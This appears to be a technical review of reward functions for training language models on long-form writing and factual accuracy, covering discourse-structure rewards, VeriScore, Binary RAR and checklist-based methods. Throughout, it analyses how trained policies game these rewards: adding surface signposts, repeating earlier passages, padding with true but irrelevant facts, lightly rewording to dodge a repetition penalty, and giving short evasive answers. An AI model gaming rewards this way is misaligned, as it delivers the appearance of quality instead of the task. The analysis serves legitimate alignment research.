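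In another test, the models summarised 5,000 US government reports, a task outside their training data. ROUGE measures how much a summary overlaps with an expert's. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both summaries have in the same order.

| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.21 | 20.13 | 50.39 |
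| Preference reward model | 53.25 | 20.25 | 50.47 |
| Judge of structure | 55.45 | 21.43 | 52.30 |
| Authorship classifier | 55.86 | 21.72 | 52.81 |

Both structural rewards improved all three measures by more than the preference reward model did. This is useful evidence because the policy had trained on essays and could not have learned to exploit ROUGE. But ROUGE is a weak measure of organisation. A model that had learned to write closer to the requested length might match more of a 550-word summary without organising its own text any better.

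The experiments also do not show how much the motif rewards contributed. None of the six models was trained on the classifier's estimate alone, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of rewarding individual tokens from the effect of the final score.

### Better organisation or more signposts

After training with the judge, the policy used more connectives, such as "therefore", "however" and "moreover", and more section headings, such as "Introduction", "Claim 1" and "Conclusion". Kim and colleagues regard these changes as improvements, along with a better progression of ideas. Headings and connectives can help a reader follow an argument, but they are also easy to add to an essay that doesn't make one.

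The parsed trees do not settle whether the text is more hierarchical. Kim and colleagues cite a significant increase in Joint relations as a sign that it is, but Joint sets no conditions on its parts, so a list of separate claims under neat headings could well produce the same increase.

GPT-4o's verdicts are not decisive either, because LLM judges may share a bias toward visible structure. A more direct test would compare the judge's scores for ordinary essays and for copies that add only headings and connectives, but Kim and colleagues do not report such a test.

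Two sample essays in the paper's appendix give reason for doubt. Both respond to a prompt to argue *against* the view that there is no universal right or wrong. The shorter one begins by calling this view misguided but concedes in its conclusion that "there may be no universal right or wrong perspective". The longer one introduces nearly every paragraph with a phrase such as "One example of this" or "Another criticism", and closes by repeating its opening sentence almost word for word, without reaching a verdict.

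The longer essay also names John Stuart Mill as one of the most prominent supporters of relativism. Mill was a utilitarian who argued that all actions should be judged by a single standard, their effect on happiness. The mistake is in a well-formed paragraph that presents the opposing view before the essay criticises it, as a good writer would. A larger model would be less likely to get Mill wrong, but neither reward measures factual accuracy, so neither would reliably discourage the error.

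### What the classifier measures

Kim and colleagues found little or no correlation between the judge's scores and the classifier's. They conclude that the two are complementary, with the judge improving readability and the classifier improving deeper coherence. The finding is consistent with that conclusion, but it could also mean that the classifier measures something other than structure, and there is little evidence that it measures coherence.

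The judge's scores correlated at least moderately with human grades. Kim and colleagues did not test the classifier in the same way, reasoning that *Threads of Subtlety* had already validated the method. But that paper validated it for detecting whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A classifier that does this perfectly should give a high score to any human text, whether a rambling forum post or a careful essay, and a low score to a superbly organised essay by a language model.

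Even as a detector, the classifier depends mostly on wording. *Threads of Subtlety* measured detection with F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1.

| Information available | Familiar sources | Unfamiliar sources | Unfamiliar and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motifs only | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Text only | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
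| Text and motifs | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.62 |

Motifs alone were poor evidence of authorship. Adding them to the text helped little on familiar sources but considerably more on unfamiliar ones, which is encouraging for a reward, because training moves a policy's writing away from what the classifier has seen. Paraphrasing individual sentences also changed the lower parts of the trees more than the parts near the root, so rewording alone may not alter the larger structure much. Still, a policy trained against this classifier can probably raise its score through vocabulary and style as well as structure. Kim and colleagues' experiments do not include a text-only classifier, which would show how much the motifs mattered.

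The structures typical of human writing also vary with the kind of text. *Under the Surface* (2024) found that people used more Temporal and Evaluation relations in Yelp reviews, while language models used more Background relations. In the long stories that *Threads of Subtlety* examined, Temporal relations were more typical of machines. A reward for Temporal motifs would therefore make reviews look more human and stories less so. Rewarding a fixed set of motifs might also reduce the variety that distinguishes human writing and lead to a structural equivalent of the stock openings that Wu and colleagues observed.

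The limit of 400 to 512 tokens is a more basic problem for long texts. A 1,000-token essay needs two or three separate trees, and a 14,000-token output of the kind LongWriter-Zero produces would need about 30. No relation can connect one segment to another, so if the last segment contradicts or repeats the first, both trees can still look normal.

Combining the counts also discards the order of the segments. Moving an essay's final 500 tokens to the beginning would not change the motif counts, provided the segment boundaries stayed in the same places. The classifier might still detect the change from the text, but the version in *Threads of Subtlety* accepts only 4,096 tokens. Kim and colleagues call the segmentation a technical limitation and leave it to future work. Until someone removes this limitation, the RST part of the reward measures structure only within passages of a few hundred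 words.

Parsing errors add noise even within those passages. *Threads of Subtlety* acknowledges that its trees may be wrong in places, because relations are often ambiguous and there are few hand-labelled trees for training parsers.

### Coherence beyond neighbouring sentences

Problems over longer distances matter because fluent models still tend to have them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Which course?*, say that such models often struggle with global consistency and with planning across a text. One way to connect distant passages is to track entities, the people and things a text keeps mentioning.

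Liu and Strube (2025), in *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment*, linked any two sentences that mentioned the same thing, however far apart they were. They also labelled the relations between adjacent sentences, using the Penn Discourse Treebank scheme, which does not require a tree for the whole text. In one of their examples, a man called John has trouble getting to the airport. If the last sentence says that Maria couldn't get there, the relation "result" may still seem to hold, but the text no longer makes sense, and the problem shows up as a missing link to John.

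Liu and Strube gave these links to Llama-3.1-8B as a list, with entries such as "sentence 1, reason, sentence 2", and asked it to rate each text's coherence as low, medium or high. The table shows how often the model's ratings matched human ratings, before and after they fine-tuned it on rated examples.

| Texts | Before fine-tuning: text only | With links | After fine-tuning: text only | With links |
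|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, forum posts and reviews | 40.9% | 46.9% | 59.0% | 61.3% |
| Stories by GPT-3 | 50.1% | 53.8% | 65.0% | 67.3% |
| Essays by learners of English | 51.4% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 78.4% |

The links improved accuracy by about 4 to 6 points before fine-tuning but only 1 to 2 points afterwards. Liu and Strube suggest that fine-tuning teaches the model to pick up much of the same information from the text itself. If so, a developer with plenty of human coherence ratings may gain little by adding a parser to the reward.

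How the links enter the model also matters, though. When Liu and Strube built a separate network to combine them with Llama's representations of the sentences, the links added about 4 to 6 points even with training. This version also recognised bad essays much better. On one essay prompt, where over 90% of the training examples had medium or high ratings, accuracy on the low-rated essays rose from 66.7% to 81.2%. A reward model that misses incoherent essays doesn't penalise a policy for writing them, so this improvement may matter more than the average gain.

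The links also helped with unfamiliar texts. After training on emails from the company Enron, the separate network was 53.8% accurate on other emails, posts and reviews, compared with 47.5% without the links. Even with the links, it was wrong nearly half the time on a task with three possible answers. By contrast, Liu and Strube cite a model from 2021 that told original texts from shuffled copies with almost 98% accuracy. Current policies rarely write sentences in a random order, so a reward would need to distinguish between ordinary texts, which is much harder.

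Liu and Strube did not train a policy against their assessor. Entity links have a weakness as a reward, because a passage that repeats an earlier one mentions the same people and things and so creates many links without adding anything. In one of their examples, the model gave a medium rating to an email about several unrelated topics when it was given only the text or the text with entity links. With discourse relations added, it correctly rated the email low.

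*READ More than What You See* (2026) encountered the repetition problem when training a model to write audio descriptions, which narrate a film's visual content for people who cannot see it. It rewarded each description for coherence with the preceding ones, and the model learned to earn this reward by repeating them, which made its new descriptions less distinctive. The paper fixed this by masking copied material so that it earned no coherence reward. A long-form version would also have to recognise paraphrases, since LongWriter-Zero's policy learned to avoid a repetition penalty by changing a few words.

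## Building a reward from checked claims

A scorer needs outside evidence to catch an error like the one about John Stuart Mill. A long text usually mixes true and false statements, so most systems divide it into claims, check each one separately, and calculate a score from the results. Researchers first used this method to evaluate finished models and later used it for training.

### Checking a biography claim by claim

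Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked language models for short biographies of 183 people and checked them against Wikipedia. The automatic version of their procedure has four steps:

1. A language model splits each sentence into short claims, each with one piece of information.
2. A search tool finds the five passages on the person's Wikipedia page that best match each claim.
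3. A language model reads the claim and the passages, then decides whether the claim is true.
4. A program divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims.

In one biography, of the singer and actress Ylona Garcia, a sentence named three TV shows in which she had appeared. It contained eight claims, and human fact-checkers gave them these labels:

| Label | Claims |
|---|---|
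| Supported (4) | Garcia has been on various TV shows. She was on *ASAP*. *ASAP* is a TV show. Its name is short for "All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party". |
| Not supported (2) | She was in *Annika PINTAsera*. She was in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*. |
| Irrelevant (2) | *Annika PINTAsera* is a TV show. So is *Maalaala Mo Kaya*. |

Claims that merely expand on an unsupported claim are irrelevant and count against the text. The sentence therefore has a factual precision of 4/8, or 50%. A single verdict on the whole sentence would hide its mix of supported and unsupported claims, a mix that Min and colleagues found in about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences.

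All eight claims have equal weight, so the claim that *ASAP* is a TV show counts as much as the claim that Garcia appeared on it. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists equal importance as one of FActScore's three assumptions. The other two are that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source does not contradict itself. Wikipedia biographies come reasonably close to meeting those two. Equal weighting becomes a bigger problem when the score is used as a reward, because a policy then gets as much reward for a trivial claim as for an important one.

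The evidence in step 2 brings the model's estimate of how many claims are supported much closer to the human one. Human checkers found support for 42.5% of the claims by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. ChatGPT estimated 82.1% when it judged the claims from memory and 47.6% when it had the passages.

Min and colleagues' best automatic checkers came within two percentage points of the human scores. But those scores were averages over many biographies, in which wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims partly cancel out. A reward has to score each answer correctly, which is harder.

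### From FActScore to VeriScore

FActScore suits biographies, which consist largely of simple facts about named people and places. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind extended the method to other topics with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. SAFE searches for evidence on Google instead of Wikipedia. Before checking the claims, it replaces vague references such as "he" with names and discards claims that seem irrelevant to the question.

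*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports several faults in the claims that SAFE extracted. Some were impossible to check, such as "My grandpa assembled a TV", and others were trivial, such as "3.2 is a number". Some overlapped: from a passage about Longwood House, SAFE extracted separate claims that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. SAFE's relevance check also removed 11% of the claims from five texts, though more than half of the removed claims were relevant.

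VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as descriptions of a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it. "Jensen Huang founded Nvidia in California in 1993" is one such claim. The extractor skips opinions, advice, hypothetical cases and fiction. It reads each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns without a separate step. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query, and a language model compares the claim with up to ten results.

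Three annotators compared the two systems' lists of claims for 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. A reward based on verifiable claims has almost nothing to measure in fiction, though, because VeriScore found about two such claims per sentence in biographies but only three per hundred sentences in stories.

### Unsupported claims and missing facts

An unsupported claim may still be true. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with their search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. Because contradictions were rare, VeriScore combines them with the inconclusive cases in one "unsupported" category.

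Song and colleagues investigated 15 of the inconclusive claims further. They confirmed one, found weak evidence against another, and judged two too vague to check. The other 11 stayed unresolved. Min and colleagues similarly checked 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people and found that three were true according to sources other than Wikipedia.

Claims that connect facts are especially hard to verify. One text in Song and colleagues' study claimed that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A search may confirm both the victory and the reputation without showing that one strengthened the other. A policy trained to avoid unsupported claims may therefore learn to avoid explaining and interpreting facts as well as inventing them. That would work against a reward for discourse structure, which depends on connections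 between facts.

Factual precision also doesn't measure what a text leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a largely accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Measuring recall, the share of relevant facts that an answer includes, would require a list of everything the answer should contain, which nobody has for most open-ended questions.

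SAFE and VeriScore instead use a constant, K, for the number of supported claims that counts as full recall:

recall = min(F / K, 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where F is the number of supported claims. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in different models' answers to the same kind of prompt, which was 26 for biographies. A biography with 13 claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.67. Another with 26 supported claims out of 40 scores 0.79, despite its 14 unsupported claims.

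The score can therefore penalise concise answers. On a set of questions that mostly needed short answers, where K was only 4, 74.7% of GPT-4o's claims were supported, compared with 72.7% of Claude 3 Haiku's. GPT-4o still scored lower because it made 3.4 claims per answer, while Haiku made 5.5. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses this score as its main test of accuracy, with GPT-5 as the checker.

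### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026; earlier version August 2025) turned VeriScore into a reward for online reinforcement learning, which scores new answers throughout training. FLAME had used a fact checker only to prepare pairs of answers before training.

Chen and colleagues wanted to improve the factual accuracy of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Across six sets of factual questions, DeepSeek-R1 had an average precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code did not train the models for factual accuracy.

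Their reward for an answer with F supported claims out of a total of T is

F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The first term is close to factual precision. The second rewards detail, with each additional claim adding less than the one before. The third rewards relevance and general quality. λ and μ set the weights of the second and third terms. An answer in the wrong format receives −1 instead.

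To judge relevance, the original model writes its own answer to the question and decides whether the policy's answer is better. Its prompt includes an instruction not to verify facts, because the first term already covers factual accuracy.

Chen and colleagues give a reason for each term they add to precision. A policy rewarded only for precision could state one safe fact and stop. If the reward added only a count of supported claims, the policy could recite the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

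The weight on detail determines how many unsupported claims an answer can make and still earn a high reward. The table below compares two equally relevant answers, so it omits the third term. One answer makes 10 claims, all supported, and the other makes 50, of which 40 are supported. The logarithms are natural.

| | 10 of 10 supported | 40 of 50 supported |
|---|---|---|
| Precision term | 0.909 | 0.784 |
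| Precision and detail, λ = 0.01 | 0.933 | 0.821 |
| Precision and detail, λ = 0.1 | 1.149 | 1.156 |

At the lower weight, the answer without errors wins easily. At the higher weight, the answer with ten unsupported claims wins narrowly.

If λ is zero, adding one more claim raises the expected reward when the claim's chance of being supported is greater than F / (T + 1). For the longer answer in the table, that threshold is 78%. With λ at 0.1, it falls to about 70%, so the policy can gain by adding claims that would fail the check nearly 30% of the time.

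A claim that is certain to be supported always raises the first term, even if it is irrelevant to the question. Only the relevance term discourages such filler. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their policy who Leon Wildes was. Wildes was the New York lawyer who fought John Lennon's deportation from the United States. The policy's answer described him as an immigration attorney, stated that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

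### What the reward achieved

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 7,000 questions, such as how anti-reflective coatings work, that a larger model had written. For 3,000 of these questions, they had Llama write ten answers each and trained it to imitate the most precise one. The chains of thought in these answers followed hand-written examples of recalling facts, double-checking dates and names, and leaving out anything doubtful.

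They used the other questions for GRPO, with four answers to each. Their version subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so small differences between rewards remain small. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model with DPO on 3,700 pairs of answers that were similar in length but differed in precision.

The table gives averages over six test sets. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's to determine the win rates.

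| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Imitation | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

GRPO raised precision by 23.1 points and the number of supported claims by 23%. It also cut unsupported claims from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer. On biographies, precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half of the claims still lacked support, and many of these were probably errors.

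DPO achieved almost the same precision, but GPT-4o usually preferred the original model's answers to the DPO model's. The comparison does not isolate the effect of online training, because Chen and colleagues chose the DPO pairs without considering relevance. They also ran GRPO with different combinations of the reward's terms, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
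|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

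GRPO on precision alone had a win rate of 43.5%, about 6 points higher than DPO. Adding the relevance term raised it by another 11 points. Relevance therefore seems to account for more of GRPO's advantage than the switch to online training.

The main result comes from a model with λ set to zero, so its reward did not include the detail term. Chen and colleagues had warned that rewarding precision alone tends to make answers shorter and less detailed. That did not happen in this run, where the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, but the answers did become less relevant.

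The "+1" in the first term may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues included it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also penalises very short answers. One supported claim out of one scores 0.5, while ten out of ten score 0.91. A policy that stated only one safe fact would lose much of its reward.

Adding the detail term without the relevance term produced the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that this model's answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. A developer who looked only at the factual measures would have chosen this model.

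The final row shows the downside of weighting detail heavily. Each answer contained about 15 more supported claims than the main model's answers, but also 6 more unsupported ones. Precision fell by only about one point, so it barely reflects the extra errors a reader would encounter.

In a sample answer about New York's Bellevue Hospital, the original model named the wrong founder, made up a figure for annual emergency visits, and claimed that the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine had worked there as a psychiatrist. The trained model's answer left out all of these claims but still had some padding. It gave the founding date and the address twice each and ended with a paragraph of general praise.

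No human raters checked these results. Chen and colleagues cite the cost of human evaluation, which Min and colleagues had put at about $4 per biography. They acknowledge that a policy trained on VeriScore may learn its quirks. To reduce that risk, they ran VeriScore with different language models in training and in the final tests, and used a different judge for the win rates.

### Making the checker fast enough

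Claim checking is slow because each answer requires dozens of searches and calls to a language model. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues' GRPO run needed scores for roughly 16,000 answers, which would take 22 days if VeriScore checked them one after another.

They reduced the time to less than five seconds per answer by doing most of the work in parallel. Their version of VeriScore extracts claims from all of an answer's sentences at once, then verifies all the claims at once. It also starts each Google search without waiting for the previous one to finish. At five seconds each, 16,000 answers would take about 22 hours. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is another attempt to speed up VeriScore.

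The faster version needs a lot of hardware. Eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct ran on 32 H100 GPUs to extract and verify the claims, as many GPUs as the training used. Commercial models would also have been expensive. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to check 400 answers with them, and at that price 16,000 answers would cost more than $41,000.

### Rewarding what the base model already knows

Another way to reduce the work during training is to do the searches beforehand. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that a language model learns most of its facts in pretraining, so later training should teach it to state more of the facts it has learned and make fewer claims that go beyond them.

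For each of about 13,000 questions, Li and colleagues had the base model write an answer. They extracted the claims from each answer and checked them against a local copy of Wikipedia. After removing duplicates and minor facts, they kept the supported claims as a checklist for that question, averaging about 11 items. They also used the supported and refuted claims to fine-tune a copy of the base model as a truthfulness scorer, which estimates the probability that a claim is true without access to evidence.

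During training, a small verifier compares each new answer with the checklist and marks every item as correct, contradicted or missing. This gives two scores:

- recall = correct items / all items
- checklist precision = correct items / (correct + contradicted items)

The truthfulness scorer then rates every claim in the answer, including those that are not on the checklist, and averages the probabilities. With the weights that Li and colleagues preferred, the factual part of the reward is

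¼ × recall + ¼ × checklist precision + ½ × truthfulness

Suppose an answer gets six of ten items right, contradicts one and omits three, and its claims have an average probability of 0.8. Its recall is 0.6 and its checklist precision is 0.86, so the factual reward is 0.76. Li and colleagues add a small reward from a preference reward model, and penalties for bad formatting and for answers longer than about 850 tokens.

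The checklist gives each question its own list of expected facts, which is a better basis for recall than a constant such as K. It would also help with the Leon Wildes problem, because an essay on immigration law would miss most items on a checklist about Wildes. The truthfulness scorer would still score the essay's true but irrelevant claims highly.

Li and colleagues tested different versions of the reward on the base model Qwen2.5-14B. The table's first results column covers biographies, and the others cover LongFact, a set of questions on many topics. Recall on LongFact uses K = 64, and the win rates are based on GPT-4.1's judgments.

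| Reward | Precision on biographies | LongFact recall | LongFact precision | LongFact win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.8% | 61.4% | 68.5% | – |
| FActScore | 54.8% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 54.7% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 72.9% | 67.2% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 63.3% | 79.3% | 36.8% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 61.2% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 94.6% |

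The checklist alone improved coverage but did little for precision. The truthfulness scorer alone greatly improved precision, but on a third test set, LongWiki, it reduced recall from 66.1% to 36.9%. The model was saying less, a problem that Chen and colleagues had warned about but did not see in their own run.

The 94.6% win rate is less impressive than it looks because it was measured against a base model that had not been trained as an assistant and had only ten examples in its prompt. A better test started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which already had that training. Recall on LongFact rose from 41.2% to 68.6% and precision from 78.8% to 80.8%, so most of the improvement was in coverage.

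A simpler reward can achieve much of that gain. In runs that started from a reasoning model, training on FActScore left LongFact recall at about 41%. When Li and colleagues added a reward for the number of claims, recall rose to 65.2%, close to the 66.8% from their own method. Their method still had a higher win rate (79.3% against 70.3%).

Its clearest advantage is speed. Calculating the rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore. Preparing the checklists and scorers took about 20 hours, but developers can reuse them in later runs. Li and colleagues estimate that a single run of 100 steps saves about 26 hours.

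The main weakness of this approach is that it depends on the base model's knowledge, which is incomplete and sometimes wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their reward could reinforce the base model's mistakes. They rely on the Wikipedia labels to correct some of these mistakes, but the truthfulness scorer still scores new claims without consulting a source. It was about 83% accurate on a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, and it probably makes many of the same mistakes as the base model.

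The checklist has a related gap, since it can include only facts that the base model mentioned during preparation. If the base model never brought up John Lennon when writing about Leon Wildes, the policy would lose no recall for leaving him out.

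## Choosing between a pass-or-fail verdict and partial credit

Rewards built from checked claims usually give partial credit, so an answer with 40 supported claims out of 50 scores higher than one with 30. A pass-or-fail reward gives nothing to an answer with even one error. In October 2025, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) proposed a pass-or-fail reward called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR). *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2026), the later version of their paper, argues that policies learn to exploit partial credit and that a pass-or-fail verdict is harder to exploit.

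### How Binary RAR scores an answer

The researchers took training prompts from real chatbot conversations and kept those that called for checkable facts. For each prompt, they saved up to ten web pages from a Google search. Scoring an answer then takes three steps:

1. A keyword search picks eight passages, of up to 512 tokens each, from the saved pages.
2. A checker, the language model Qwen3-32B, reads the passages and the whole answer and looks for contradictions between them.
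3. The answer receives 1 if the checker finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

The checker looks for contradictions between the whole answer and the evidence, instead of dividing the answer into claims and looking for support. Unlike VeriScore, it therefore lets a claim pass when the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it. This protects true claims whose evidence the search missed, but it also lets through an invented detail about an obscure person if the saved pages don't cover it. The checker's prompt says that leaving information out is not an error.

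### The case against partial credit

Partial credit can teach a policy to favour claims that are easy to confirm. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but one scores 0.80 and the other 0.78 because the checker failed to confirm a true claim. GRPO can turn this small difference into as large an advantage as a big difference would produce, and the effect builds up over many updates. In the Binary RAR work, a model trained on VeriScore added correct but irrelevant facts and replaced details with general statements that were trivially true. With a pass-or-fail reward, two answers that both pass receive the same score, so the policy gains nothing by choosing the one that is easier to confirm.

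*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* also gives a theoretical argument, that Binary RAR makes answers with errors less probable but preserves the distribution of error-free answers. The reason lies in the KL penalty. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference model's probability × e^(reward / β)

A pass-or-fail verdict gives every error-free answer a reward of 1, so their probabilities all grow by the same factor. Suppose a reference model writes a detailed error-free answer 10% of the time, a brief error-free answer 10% of the time, and an answer with errors 80% of the time. If the factor is 4, the detailed and brief answers are still equally likely, at 40% each, and the probability of an answer with errors falls to 20%.

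To test the reward, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B separately on Binary RAR, on VeriScore and on an LLM judge's score for general quality. The hallucination rates below come from biographies and from WildHallucinations, a set of questions about many kinds of people, places and things. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 compares the model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and the win rate corrects for answer length.

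| Training | Hallucination rate, biographies | Hallucination rate, WildHallucinations | Average of the two | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.4% | 53.0% |
| LLM judge | 80.4% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% | 53.9% |

Binary RAR's lead over VeriScore in accuracy comes almost entirely from the biographies. The larger difference is in answer quality. VeriScore lowered the model's AlpacaEval win rate by 12.5 points, and Binary RAR lowered it by less than one. VeriScore's drop was this large even though the researchers stopped its run at 1,000 steps, half the usual number, to limit the damage to general benchmarks. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, Binary RAR had a clear lead in accuracy, with an average hallucination rate of 37.7% against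 VeriScore's 46.9%, and VeriScore lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by only 3.3 points.

The LLM judge made the policy less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error in an answer raised the judge's score by only 0.1, because the judge gave more weight to elaboration.

### Which part of the design matters

Unlike VeriScore, Binary RAR checks the whole answer, counts only contradictions as errors, and gives a yes-or-no score. The experiments also included rewards that changed some of these features.

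| Reward | What the checker judges | What counts as an error | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary VeriScore | Each claim | Lack of support | 1 if VeriScore is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | Still sensitive to style, with lower answer quality |
| Conflict-only VeriScore | Each claim | Contradiction | Share of claims not contradicted | Correct but less relevant statements |
| Rating-based RAR | Whole answer | Contradiction | 0 to 10 | Policy exploited the checker's taste in style |
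| Binary RAR | Whole answer | Contradiction | 1 or 0 | Answer quality preserved |

They conclude that the method needs both the whole-answer check and the yes-or-no score. But the first variant is a weak test of pass-or-fail scoring, because its threshold lets an answer pass with many unsupported claims. The 0-to-10 rating is also not quite partial credit, because the prompt defines it mainly as the checker's confidence that the answer contains no error. A long answer with one clear mistake should therefore score about 3 or 4, however much of it is correct.

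Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) offer a closer comparison in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. Their main reward for long answers is 1 if every claim has support and 0 otherwise. They also trained with the share of supported claims as the reward, using the same claim-based checking method. Partial credit gave marginally better claim-level accuracy and made little difference to the proportion of fully correct answers. This suggests that, at least for accuracy, the choice between the two rewards matters less than the Binary RAR results imply.

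### The incentive to say less

A pass-or-fail reward for accuracy gives a policy no reason to include information. Adding a claim that has probability p of being right multiplies the answer's chance of passing by p, which can never raise that chance, and an answer with no claims always passes. Under partial credit, a claim that is reliable enough can raise the expected reward.

Binary RAR relies on the KL penalty to keep the policy from saying too little. With the KL coefficient β at 0.001, the policy exploited the reward by giving very short, uninformative answers, which lowered both the hallucination rate and the AlpacaEval win rate. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. Models can therefore cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers when the penalty is too weak, contrary to the paper's summary for general readers.

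Answers can become shorter even under the theoretical guarantee. Suppose half of a reference model's answers contain 10 claims and half contain 50, and each claim is right 95% of the time. About 60% of the short answers are free of errors, compared with 8% of the long ones. If training removed every answer with an error and kept the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, 89% of the remaining answers would be short, and the average answer would shrink from 30 claims to about 15.

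Wang and colleagues trained without a KL penalty and describe brief, evasive answers as a common failure. Their reward already subtracted up to 0.2 for answers with little information. But an uninformative answer with full support still received 0.8, while an informative answer with one unsupported claim received 0.

They tried two stronger remedies. The first rewarded answers that an LLM judge rated more informative than the original model's. It did not meaningfully increase the number of claims, perhaps because the judge marked down the errors in the original model's longer answers. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer. This made answers longer but produced the lowest accuracy on all three of their long-form tests.

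A later study, *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), gave each question a checklist of points that a good answer should cover. It compared a pass-or-fail reward with one weighted 50% on the pass-or-fail verdict, 40% on checklist coverage and 10% on relevance. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences per answer | Win rate in creative writing |
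|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Pass-or-fail only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Combined reward | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |

Pass-or-fail training almost doubled the share of fully supported answers but made them less complete. It also halved the win rate in creative writing, which the training had not targeted. The combined reward improved every measure, though accuracy improved much less. It still gives no partial credit for accuracy, but one bad sentence no longer cancels the credit for everything else.

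### Long texts and missing signals

Pass-or-fail rewards become harder to use as texts get longer. If each claim is correct with probability p, independently of the others, an answer with n claims is error-free with probability pⁿ. The next table shows results for p = 0.95 and a checker that finds every error. The last column gives the share of eight-answer groups, the size used in Binary RAR, in which every answer gets the same reward.

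| Claims per answer | Chance of passing | Groups with no training signal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 2% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 53% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 95% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 99.97% |

When a group of long answers gives no signal, it is nearly always because every answer failed. Binary RAR's training typically ran for 2,000 steps with 16 prompts each, which makes 32,000 groups at one group per prompt. If each answer made 200 claims, only about nine of those groups would contain a passing answer. For half of such answers to pass, each claim would need a 99.7% chance of being right.

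Even when a group contains both passes and failures, a pass-or-fail verdict gives every failing answer the same score. If one of eight answers passes, standard GRPO gives it an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. An answer with one wrong date receives the same −0.4 as an answer that is wrong throughout.

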